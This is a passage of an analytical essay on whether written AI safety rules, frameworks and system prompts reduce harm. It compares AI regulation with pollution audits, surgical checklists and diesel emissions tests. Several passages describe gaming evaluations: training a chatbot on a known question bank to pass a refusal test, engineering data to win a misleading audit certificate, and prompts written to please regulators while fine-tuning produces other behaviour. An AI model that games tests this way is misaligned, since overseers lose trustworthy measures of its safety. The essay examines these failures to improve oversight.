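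up to the point where no harm remains. H is the vendor's exposure to enforcement through its own openness and its customer's monitoring, and Δ is the exposure that independent auditors add. The vendor meets the minimum standard of openness and stops there, because going further would cost money and help others prove a case against it. Burnat and Davidson use the term "proxy compliance" when a vendor does this while reducing harm by less than would be best for society.

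Vendors do less to prevent harm when customers cannot easily switch. Evidence of harm is of little use to customers who can neither leave nor credibly threaten to, so they monitor less and the vendor has less to fear. In the worked example, the chance of harm is 60 per cent if the vendor does nothing. With a locked-in customer and no independent audits, the vendor reduces it to 37 per cent. Making it easier to switch lowers it to 27 per cent, and adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero.

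The zero is weak evidence because the model assumes that enough spending removes all risk. The model also has only one vendor and leaves out attackers and reputation, and Burnat and Davidson present its numbers as illustrations. They also accept something close to Power's point, that an audit that exists for show adds little to Δ. The model's useful prediction is that when regulators or researchers gain independent access to a product, the gap between the performance its vendor reports and the performance outsiders measure should narrow, and the vendor should spend more on mitigation. Burnat and Davidson suggest looking at sectors that adopt procurement requirements at different times. If harm falls just as much after a requirement that gives nobody new evidence, that would count against their explanation.

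### Scoring well on the test

A regulator might require a test score instead of paperwork. But in 1975, writing about monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships that had looked dependable tended to break down once the authorities used them to control the economy. People now use "Goodhart's law" for the general claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

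The claim holds only when a measure captures just part of what matters, people are rewarded for scoring well, and raising the score is easier than improving the thing itself. If the easiest way to pass a test is to build a good safeguard, the test can remain useful even when people aim to pass it.

A chatbot's score on China's refusal test can depend on whether the inspector uses questions it was not trained on. Suppose a provider trains its chatbot on its own question bank, so that the chatbot refuses every question in the bank but only 70 per cent of similar new ones. It would score 100 per cent if the inspector drew all 300 test questions from the bank, but about 85 per cent, below the pass mark of 95, if half the questions were new.

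A model can pass a cryptographic audit and still perform badly. Some auditing schemes use zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) attacked such schemes by engineering a model's training data. They obtained a certificate of more than 99 per cent accuracy on the audit data for a model that scored below 30 per cent on fresh samples of the same kind. The certificate was true, but it covered only the audit data. Luck and colleagues also designed a protocol that prevents this failure and proved that it meets a stricter definition of security.

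*Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) makes a broader criticism of technical methods for verifying claims about AI. Researchers have to simplify a governance problem to turn it into something a computer can check, and the paper argues that the field shares assumptions that nobody has examined properly. A dishonest developer can exploit whatever the simplification leaves out, and the proof then creates unwarranted trust in the system.

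*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* argues that outsiders cannot hold a developer to loose ethical principles, and that developers should make precise claims which others can check. This seems right, and most companies still fall short. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 public claims by 12 model developers and rated only 21 per cent as directly verifiable from the information released with them. But a precise claim about the wrong thing is still a poor safeguard, so someone has to check whether the claim covers the harm before checking whether it is true.

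Goodhart's law is fairly easy to test here. Researchers could measure systems on an official test and on fresh questions of the same kind, before and after the official test becomes a condition of sale. If the law holds, scores on the official test will rise faster than scores on the fresh questions. If both rise together, the official test still measures what it is meant to measure.

### Reading an instruction as a person would

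The arguments about cost and test scores mostly concern companies that don't want to pay for protection. Neumann and colleagues describe a failure that can occur without any bad motive. They argue that an official who reads a system prompt can't reliably infer what the company intends or how the model will behave.

A prompt may not show what the company intends, because it is only one influence on the model. Neumann and colleagues note that a provider could write a prompt to please the regulator and use fine-tuning, or code hidden in the prompt, to produce different behaviour. Even when the company is sincere, the prompt may not predict how the model behaves. "Truth-seeking", for example, might require a model to give sources, state its uncertainty, separate fact from opinion or refuse a false premise. A human reader can ask the author which of these the word covers, but a model may simply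 state its uncertainty in one answer and show false confidence in the next.

An official who approves the prompt therefore certifies what the system is meant to do, not whether it does it, and a well-written prompt makes the compliance illusion more convincing. Neumann and colleagues also worry that, because prompts are so cheap and easy to edit, governments and companies will use them for one purpose after another without evidence that they work for each.

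If a model followed instructions very faithfully, its prompt would be a much better guide to its behaviour. Neumann and colleagues argue that better models would not solve the problem because it is structural, since the text only represents the constraints that someone intended. They accept that prompts affect what models do, but their claim is too strong if it means that prompts can never predict behaviour well. Even so, nobody could know that a model had become so faithful without testing its behaviour, so testing would still be necessary.

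An experiment could measure how much an official learns about a model's behaviour from reading its system prompt. Experts would rate how well each of several prompts complies with a rule, and researchers would run the same model under each prompt and measure what it does. If the highly rated prompts reliably produced better behaviour, reading prompts would be a quick and useful first check. If repeating the test on other models changed which prompts worked best, officials could not sensibly approve a prompt separately from the model that uses it.

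### The case for requiring plans and records

*Management-Based Regulation* (Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, 2003) compares paper rules with the other rules a regulator could write, which is a better comparison than with an ideal rule that no regulator knows how to write. A regulator can prescribe a technology, which works when companies are similar enough for one solution to suit them all. It can require a result, which works when it can measure the result. When companies differ and results are hard to measure, it can require each company to study its own risks, plan for them and act on the plan. This uses the company's knowledge of its own operations, and the plan can change as the technology does.

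Frontier AI fits that description well. Products differ and change within months, and the worst harms are too rare for a regulator to judge a safeguard by counting them. Companies also know far more than officials about how their systems work. Coglianese and Lazer recognised that companies may not always plan in good faith, and that they need closer supervision where their interests differ from the public's, which is the situation Krawiec worries about.

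Two decades earlier, John Braithwaite's *Enforced Self-Regulation* had proposed a tougher arrangement, in which each company writes rules for its own circumstances, a public agency approves them or sends them back, and breaking an approved rule is an offence. Under California's SB 53, companies also write their own frameworks and face penalties for departing from them, but no official has to approve a framework first. If SB 53 produces weak promises, the cause may be the missing approval step rather than the idea of letting companies write the rules.

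Written duties also give other people something to check a company's conduct against. Waldman describes the Federal Trade Commission's clearest privacy rule as a ban on lying, which a company can break only by making a claim. A published framework contains many such claims. Despite their doubts about prompts, Neumann and colleagues want companies to keep version histories, which can show who changed an instruction, when and why, and expose gaps between public commitments and internal practice.

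In Burnat and Davidson's model of proxy compliance, raising the minimum standard of openness increases mitigation. In their worked example, doubling that standard from 0.2 to 0.4 on a scale of 0 to 1 cuts the chance of harm from 37 to about 25 per cent, even with the customer still locked in. That is slightly better than the result of making it easier to switch vendors. The improvement depends entirely on the documents helping someone to prove a failure. If they didn't help, the chance of harm under the same equations would be about 51 per cent, however much documentation the rule required.

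A sentence such as "we conducted extensive red-teaming" gives an investigator almost nothing to check. "Attackers with 20 hours each succeeded on 3 of 50 tasks" is also only a written claim, but another team can repeat the exercise and may get a different result. If Coglianese and Lazer are right, rules that require planning should reduce accidents, most of all where inspectors can reject a bad plan. If Krawiec's account is more accurate, companies will produce more plans and the accident rate will hardly change.

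## Field trials of safety rules outside AI

A researcher could test whether a written safety rule reduces harm or only produces paperwork by imposing it on some organisations but not others, then comparing the harm in the two groups. Nobody appears to have done this with an AI safety rule. The nearest equivalent is a survey experiment in Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, which randomly showed managers different information about AI regulation and asked how many business processes they would adopt AI in over the next year. The average answer was about 3.4. None of these managers had to comply with a rule, and their intentions are weak evidence of whether any system became safer.

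The better evidence comes from factories, hospitals and cars, where researchers have been able to measure the harm itself.

### Laws that require a plan

During the 1990s, 14 American states began requiring manufacturing plants to study their use of toxic chemicals and write plans for reducing pollution. The laws let each plant choose its own target and method. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed about 31,000 plants in states with and without such laws. Pollution was changing everywhere for other reasons, so the study compared the changes in the two groups of states.

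Plants under the planning laws reduced their toxic releases more than other plants did, and were more likely to change their processes to produce less waste. Bennear found this difference for up to six years after a state adopted its law. This is encouraging for California's SB 53, which also lets companies write their own plans.

The laws may not have caused the improvement, because states chose whether to pass them, and those that did may have been putting pressure on polluters in other ways. The plants also reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring can push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from changes in reporting rather than from lower releases.

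### Surgical checklists, first as a project and then as a mandate

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, including the patient's identity and the sponge count. The operating team confirms them aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compares 3,733 patients treated before the checklist was introduced at eight hospitals around the world with 3,955 treated afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the rate of major complications fell from 11 to 7 per cent.

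It is less clear why complications fell. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34 to 57 per cent. But at one hospital, staff already completed all six for 94 per cent of patients, and complications still fell from 11.6 to 7 per cent. At another, no patient received all six before or after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 21.4 to 5.5 per cent. Antibiotics probably explain much of the drop at the second hospital, where the share of patients who got them at the right time rose from 30 to 96 per cent and wound infections fell sharply. The drop at the first hospital is harder to attribute to the written steps. Teams had also started holding briefings before operations, which may have helped, and people often work more carefully when they know they are being studied. The study had no comparison hospitals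 without the checklist, so it cannot separate these explanations.

Ontario then tried the surgical safety checklist on a much larger scale, requiring hospitals from July 2010 to report publicly how often they used one. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared three-month periods before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant, even though the hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 per cent of operations.

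One explanation is that staff often ticked the boxes without doing the work. The patient safety researcher Lucian Leape thought such high self-reported compliance unlikely, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39 per cent of operations after it became mandatory. Deaths fell only among patients whose checklists were complete. That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because a team rushing to save a dying patient is less likely to complete the checklist.

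The hospitals also got different amounts of help. Each of the eight hospitals in the original study had a local leader, support from management, and training that included a visit from the researchers. Ontario did not require team training, although 97 of its 101 hospitals reported a special programme to introduce the checklist.

The original study may also have overestimated the effect. Urbach and colleagues note that hospitals with good results are more likely to publish them, and that nobody had tested the checklist in a randomised trial. Critics of their own study include people who had led the checklist's introduction in Canada, who wrote in a response published by Longwoods that its methods and conclusions troubled them. Their study also used a before-and-after comparison and identified complications from administrative records, which are less reliable than patients' charts.

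The Ontario result is weaker evidence against checklists than it first appears. The estimated reduction in the odds of death was 9 per cent, with a confidence interval running from a 20 per cent reduction to a 3 per cent increase. The mandate is very unlikely to have nearly halved deaths, as the earlier study might have led people to hope, but it may have reduced them by a smaller amount. The result casts much more doubt on the usefulness of the compliance figures. When almost every hospital reports nearly perfect compliance, a regulator can't use the reports to find the hospitals where the checklist is failing.

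### Auditors whom the plant does not choose

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution three times a year. To prevent cheating, the rules required auditors to be recertified every two years and barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors could also lose their certification for a false report. But plants chose and paid their own auditors, often paying them less than it cost to take the measurements.

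*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial run with the state's regulator. About half of the 473 plants in the trial came under new rules. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

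The researchers also repeated readings at plants under the old rules and found that auditors there had falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but 59 per cent exceeded it in the repeat readings. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

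False passes fell by about 80 per cent under the new rules. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so better auditors alone do not explain the improvement.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which were still far above the limits. This fits how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 per cent where it was under one and a half times the limit.

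Duflo and colleagues changed four things at once, so the trial can't show which mattered most. But reported pollution jumped when payment for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The pollution estimate also depends partly on a few plants with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces it from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were real. They also warn that the effect could fade after two years if, for example, the engineers began colluding with the auditors.

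Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits whom, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. India's 2025 national audit rules also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*.

### Cars that passed the test

An honest tester can still produce a misleading result if the test is wrong. The EU's successive "Euro" standards cut the limit on nitrogen oxides from diesel cars from 500 to 80 milligrams per kilometre, according to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. But IVL, the Swedish Environmental Research Institute, analysed roadside measurements and found that real emissions from diesel cars had hardly changed from Euro 1 to Euro 5. The average Euro 5 diesel emitted five or six times its limit.

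These cars had all passed an official laboratory test, in which a car on rollers followed a fixed pattern of speeds at a mild temperature. Manufacturers knew the pattern in advance. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had installed software that recognised the test and reduced emissions only while it was running. Cars without such software could also pass in the laboratory and pollute heavily on the road. Grange, Farren and colleagues (2019), in *Strong Temperature Dependence for Light-Duty Diesel Vehicle NOx Emissions*, studied measurements from 300,000 British vehicles and found that diesels emitted much more NOx in cold weather, which a test in a warm laboratory would miss.

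The EU then added a road test, in which the car carries portable measuring equipment through ordinary traffic. It phased in the requirement, according to the ICCT (2016), a clean transport research group. From January 2016, regulators used the results only for monitoring. From September 2017, new models could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, or 168 milligrams per kilometre. This allowance was due to fall to 1.5 times the limit by January 2020.

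Roadside measurements from 2013 to 2023 suggest that the new test worked. TU Dresden (2025) concludes that it brought diesel emissions into line with the requirements, after newer cars had for a long time sometimes polluted more than older ones. The road test therefore improved air quality more than the laboratory test did, even though its limit was looser (168 rather than 80).

This was not a controlled trial, and the Volkswagen scandal also put pressure on manufacturers in the same years. But the limit for diesel cars stayed at 80 when regulators introduced the road test, so a stricter limit cannot explain the improvement. Earlier standards had repeatedly lowered the limit without fixing the test, and emissions on the road had barely changed.

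### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat trial and the emissions case are probably the most applicable to AI, because they concern company incentives and test design more than any particular technology. An AI developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator is in much the same position as a plant under Gujarat's old rules. A regulator could have a second team repeat a random share of the developer's safety tests on the live product, without notice, and compare the results. The emissions case illustrates a risk of tests like China's, in which the provider knows the questions in advance.

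If penalties are small, even honest audits could reveal weak safeguards without giving companies much reason to repair them. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat had good reason to believe that the regulator would shut them down, while the largest penalty for one violation of SB 53 is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue.

Measuring the outcome would also be harder. The two periods in the Ontario study included nearly 1,500 deaths, too few to rule out a 20 per cent reduction. AI-assisted weapons attacks would be far rarer than deaths after surgery, so no trial could wait for enough of them to measure an effect. Researchers would have to measure an earlier step, such as how often testers obtain dangerous instructions, and then argue separately that reducing it would prevent attacks.

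AI products also change much faster than factories or car models. In Gujarat, a plant was still recognisably the same when the engineers returned two weeks after the audit. A chatbot could have a new model, system prompt or filter by then, so a second team that got a different result would not know whether the first team had been wrong or the product had changed. The trial would need to record the configuration in use at each test, or keep a copy of it.

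AI safety rules also face deliberate attackers, unlike surgical checklists, which guard against hazards such as infection. Carmakers and factory owners did exploit their tests, but regulators knew who they were and could punish them. People trying to misuse a chatbot may be anonymous, and one person who finds a working jailbreak can share it with thousands of others. A rule could therefore reduce harmful answers in ordinary use but do nothing against determined attackers, so a trial would have to measure its effect in both cases.

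Finding a comparison group would also be difficult. Bennear could compare states because each plant stayed in one place. New York's RAISE Act starts a year after California's SB 53, but the largest developers sell the same models in both states, so comparing the two would reveal little about either law. These developers are also too few to divide into groups as Duflo and colleagues divided the plants. Many more businesses build products on the developers' models, and a regulator or a large buyer could randomly select half of those businesses for unannounced tests. After a year, it could attack the products in both groups with methods that none of the businesses had seen, and compare how many safeguards failed.

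## Studies of whether companies do what the text says

Until someone runs a trial like that, researchers can check whether companies follow the texts that already exist. A company can fall short in three ways, which a single compliance score tends to merge. It may never publish the document it promised, such as a policy on weapons requests under the weapons rule. It may publish one that is too vague to check, such as a policy that promises "appropriate" precautions against those requests. Or it may make a clear promise and not carry it out, such as promising a filter but never switching it on.

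Each failure needs its own remedy. A filing deadline can get a company to file a missing document, but it can't make a vague document specific or ensure that the company turns on a filter. Most studies so far rely on what companies publish, so they are much better at finding missing and vague documents than missing measures.

### Missing documents

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks, so it is easy to identify those that have not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group SaferAI, found that 12 companies had published one and six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not.

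Compliance is much harder to check when each company decides whether the rule applies to it. New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor check the tools for race and sex bias every year, publish the results, and tell applicants about the tools. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

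More than 5 per cent of employers may have complied, because the law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgment or substantially assists it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer without a report may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, may have posted the report where it is hard to find, or may be breaking the law. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", in which outsiders can see that some employers comply but can't tell how many don't. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

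The reports that employers did publish look suspiciously good. A common test of hiring bias divides one group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often, and a result below 0.8 is a warning sign. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports fell below 0.8. Yet in interviews for a companion study, people in the auditing business said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below 0.8. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. This may have been rational, because publishing a bad result could help a rejected applicant sue, even though Local Law 144 itself does not forbid biased tools.

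New York State's comptroller later examined how well the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's enforcement agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent never reached the agency, which is a serious fault because the system depends mostly on complaints.

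Both reviews covered only companies that had published an audit. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that the 32 names came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had collected the audits. An employer that published nothing was therefore less likely to be reviewed than one that published a flawed audit. The agency accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, but declined to look for violations that no one had complained about or to study why it received so few complaints. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it was unlikely to find much because it relied on complaints and its hotline was broken.

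California's SB 53 should have less of a problem with null compliance, because it defines its main targets by revenue and computing power. Very few companies come close to both thresholds, and none of those can plausibly claim they weren't told about the law. The New York experience is more relevant to rules that cover the many businesses building products on other companies' models. Under such rules, a regulator could require every business in a sector to declare whether it uses a covered system, so that failing to respond would itself be a breach.

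### Vague documents

Stelling and colleagues graded the 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0 per cent on a criterion it did not mention and up to 100 per cent for a complete and detailed commitment. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33. The median was 18 per cent, and Cohere had the lowest score at 8.

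The benchmark is deliberately demanding for such a young industry, so the low scores are not very surprising. But a hypothetical framework that copied the best clause any company had written for each criterion would score 54 per cent, so a typical company could triple its score using only promises its competitors have already made.

None of the 12 frameworks sets a measurable pass mark for safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 per cent, and this is the worst gap for anyone who wants to test them. Anthropic's framework does better than most. It requires that realistic attackers be "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit information" that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. Applied to the weapons rule, this identifies an adversary and a harm. But if a trained chemist gets a useful answer in one attempt out of 20, two inspectors could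 disagree about whether that is consistent, and neither could prove that the company had broken its commitment.

Some frameworks have become vaguer over time. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to having outside red teams test its safeguards. The August version dropped this commitment and replaced "would" with "may" throughout. Google DeepMind's framework had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI research as an example of one danger threshold, for models that speed up that research. The next version refers only to "historical rates". Because a weaker promise is easier to keep, a study of compliance should compare a company's conduct with its earlier promises as well as its current ones.

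The top-scoring framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, has also changed since SaferAI scored version 2.2. Version 3, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause development unilaterally. Anthropic published its reasons at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done for their changes. Anthropic also has a separate document for complying with California's SB 53. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes it as much thinner than the policy, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations. Gallagher's organization, the Midas Project, is an advocacy group that tracks changes in company policies. SaferAI chose to score the more comprehensive of the two documents, so the best score in its study may be for commitments that California cannot enforce.

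Precise limits make breaches visible. xAI's August framework limited how often a model could lie on one benchmark, and Gallagher pointed to a model, released a week later, that exceeded the limit. A reasonable argument against demanding more precision is that it puts pressure on a company's own evaluations. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's original policy, said its strict rules created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Admitting to such a capability could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky did not think the company had made unreasonable judgments as a result. This pressure seems a better reason to have someone else do the measuring than to make the threshold less precise.

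SaferAI's scores don't measure whether a company keeps its promises or has better safeguards than it describes. They also give credit for having a process even if it is badly designed, so a company could score well for defining danger thresholds that are too high to catch anything. Rankings can change a lot when scorers look beyond the framework. Meta beat Google DeepMind in this study by 21 per cent to 20, but a broader scorecard called AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

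### Missing measures

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split these into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13 per cent.

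| Commitment | Average score | One of the items |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 92% | Marks AI-generated images so that others can identify them |
| Public reporting | 64% | Reports the model's limitations |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Takes steps to protect children |
| Information sharing | 53% | Shares safety information with other companies |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Has outside experts test the model |
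| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | Supports education and training |
| Third-party reporting | 34% | Offers rewards to outsiders who find flaws |
| Security of model weights | 23% | Limits access to staff who need it |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's filters. The paper's abstract gives 17 per cent for the commitment to secure them, instead of 23. The figures differ because Palantir gets credit for all three security items in the detailed scores but for none in the text. On either figure, weight security has the least evidence behind it of any commitment. Companies may have good reasons to keep quiet about their defences, although Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company published evidence for every item.

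A zero may mean only that a company published nothing. Only seven of the 16 companies had published evidence of internal red-teaming, for example, but at least one of the other nine had probably attacked its own models too. The wording of the pledges is another source of error. Two researchers scored every item separately and at first agreed on only 76 per cent, and they blame much of the disagreement on ambiguous commitments. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it has a partnership with child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

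The high scores need to be interpreted equally carefully. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps sell the models. Companies that don't generate images or audio automatically got full marks for watermarking, while the eight that do averaged 84 per cent.

Results look much worse when researchers examine the products. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, studied 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in 38 per cent and visible deepfake labels in 8 per cent. This is compatible with the White House scores, because Wang and colleagues covered only eight developers of such models and relied on their published statements. But an official who read only those scores might think the problem nearly solved. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig's study predates the EU's marking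 rules, so it measures how much the industry still had to do, not how many companies broke the law.

Those rules, in Article 50 of the AI Act, have applied since 2 August 2026, with four extra months for systems already on the market. Providers must put a machine-readable mark in AI-generated content, partly so that social media platforms can detect and label it for users. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested whether platforms do this by uploading content they had made with ten popular generators to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled 61 per cent of the uploads that carried standard provenance signals. They also commonly stripped the signals afterwards, which makes it harder for anyone who later downloads the content to identify it as AI-generated.

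The same team collected 10,722 public posts by searching for terms related to AI and to systemic risks, a category in EU law that includes threats to elections and public health. Experts examined 500 of the posts. Only 33 per cent of the deepfakes they identified carried a label from the platform itself, and these deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. Creators may have labelled some of the others, and experts can misjudge what is fake. A missing label may also be lawful. The EU's Digital Services Act lists labelling as one way for large platforms to reduce risk but does not strictly require it, and the AI Act exempts people who post in a private capacity from its duty to disclose deepfakes.

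Labels on deepfakes are meant to stop people from being deceived, so even labelling every deepfake would not prove that the safeguard worked. Earlier experiments that Rijsbosch and colleagues review suggest that labels can help people recognise AI-generated content. Some also found that labels make people more likely to believe misleading AI content that is unlabelled. If platforms leave two-thirds of deepfakes unlabelled, this side effect could offset some of the benefit.

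These tests of generators and platforms at least show what a product does. Stelling, Wang and their colleagues scored documents without testing any company's safeguards, so a high score in either study doesn't rule out a filter that is easy to bypass.

### Rules that changed practice

Written rules have changed what some companies do. One employer told the researchers behind *Null Compliance* that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law. This is unusually good evidence that the law caused the decision, because the employer gave it as the reason. It does not show that applicants were treated more fairly, since human recruiters can also be biased and nobody has to audit them.

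Social media platforms have also changed their labelling. In an August 2025 study of TikTok accounts run by AI agents, the group AI Forensics found that TikTok itself had labelled only 1 per cent of posts. A British parliamentary briefing in January 2026 reported that X had no specific labelling measures apart from notes written by its users. Later that year, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that all four platforms they studied applied labels automatically, and that platforms applied a larger share of labels than in earlier audits. The EU's rules probably contributed, but China and California have also introduced disclosure rules, and the platforms may have had their own reasons to add labels. The earlier audits used different samples, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

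It is harder to tell what the text of company safety frameworks has changed. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, reports that at least 12 companies now have a framework, more than double the number at the start of 2025. It also describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind put stronger safeguards on new models after their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. Frameworks are supposed to trigger this response, but the update does not establish that they caused it, and the companies might have acted without them.

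In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues note that most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions are turning some practices into law. Gallagher summarises the edition as finding that the frameworks' effectiveness remains uncertain and that outsiders have made only limited assessments of whether companies comply. SaferAI scored what companies promise in their frameworks, not whether the frameworks work or whether companies follow them.

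Good behaviour may also have little to do with the rule that requires it. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used 2,303 questions to test 20 models against China's content rules, not its labelling rules. Models from outside China also complied at high rates, and the main differences seemed to concern ideology. A regulator who tested only Chinese models might have credited the rules with much behaviour that models developed elsewhere also show. Wang and colleagues could not make this kind of comparison for the White House commitments because they scored only companies that had signed, and only once.

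## Experiments on instructions given to models

Researchers can measure the effect of an instruction on a model far more easily than the effect of a law on a company. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) note in *Who Controls the Conversation?* that developers rarely publish tests of their own system prompts. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers, who often work with models that companies have since replaced. Most of their experiments test only whether a model follows its instructions in ordinary use, without an attacker.

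### Why a model can ignore its system prompt

An operating system will not delete a file if the user lacks permission, but no comparable check protects a system prompt. The model receives the system prompt, the user's messages and any documents as one sequence of text, usually with markers to show where each part begins. Developers train it to give the system prompt priority, for example by rewarding answers that follow the higher-ranking of two conflicting instructions. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that models learn this priority rather than having it programmed in, so it can fail by accident as well as under attack.

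Mu and colleagues wrote 239 test cases for 14 system prompts from assistants shared online. Some cases were compatible with the prompt and others conflicted with it. In one case, the prompt limited the assistant to writing sales emails, and the user asked for an email to Apple's chief executive about cancelling a subscription. GPT-4o declined, as the prompt required, but Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, wrote the email.

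Scores varied widely between developers. OpenAI's o3-mini passed 83 per cent of the tests and DeepSeek's R1 passed 47 per cent. R1's published format put the system prompt at the front of the conversation without a marker, and Mu and colleagues infer that following system prompts was not a high priority for DeepSeek.

### What 287 papers claim

*Prompt Governance?*, by Neumann and colleagues, is based on a systematic review of research on system prompts and similar instructions. They searched for work from 2022 to 2025, found 923 records, and kept 287 papers that made a distinct claim about what such instructions achieve. They then grouped the claims under eight goals and marked whether each claim supported using prompts for that goal or cast doubt on it. They found both kinds of claim for every goal.

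| Goal | Some papers report that | Others report that |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Stating values explicitly reduces unsafe answers | Models follow built-in values, such as helpfulness, more reliably than values a user defines |
| Accessibility | People without technical training can change a model's behaviour by editing text | People who edit a prompt often cannot predict the effect |
| Adaptability | Prompts can give a model a company's policies or a specialised role | Models lose track of instructions in long conversations |
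| Performance | Well-designed prompts improve accuracy | Prompts have no measurable effect, or slow the system down |
| Stability | Explicit priorities keep behaviour consistent | Changing the order of the instructions changes the answers |
| Security | Defensive prompts block many malicious requests | Attackers can extract the prompt or use one to cause harm |
| Implementation | Longer, more specific prompts work best | Shorter prompts work best |
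| Auditability | Good documentation lets auditors trace a prompt's history | A prompt's effect on one model may not carry over to another |

Some of these contradictions may disappear on closer inspection, because the review collects claims without weighing the strength of each experiment or tracking how the claims changed over time. If a 2023 model failed at something and a 2025 model succeeded, the review would record one claim on each side, even though the newer result had superseded the older one. The review is good evidence that a regulator should not assume a prompt works, but it can't show how often a current model follows one.

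### When the user asks for something else

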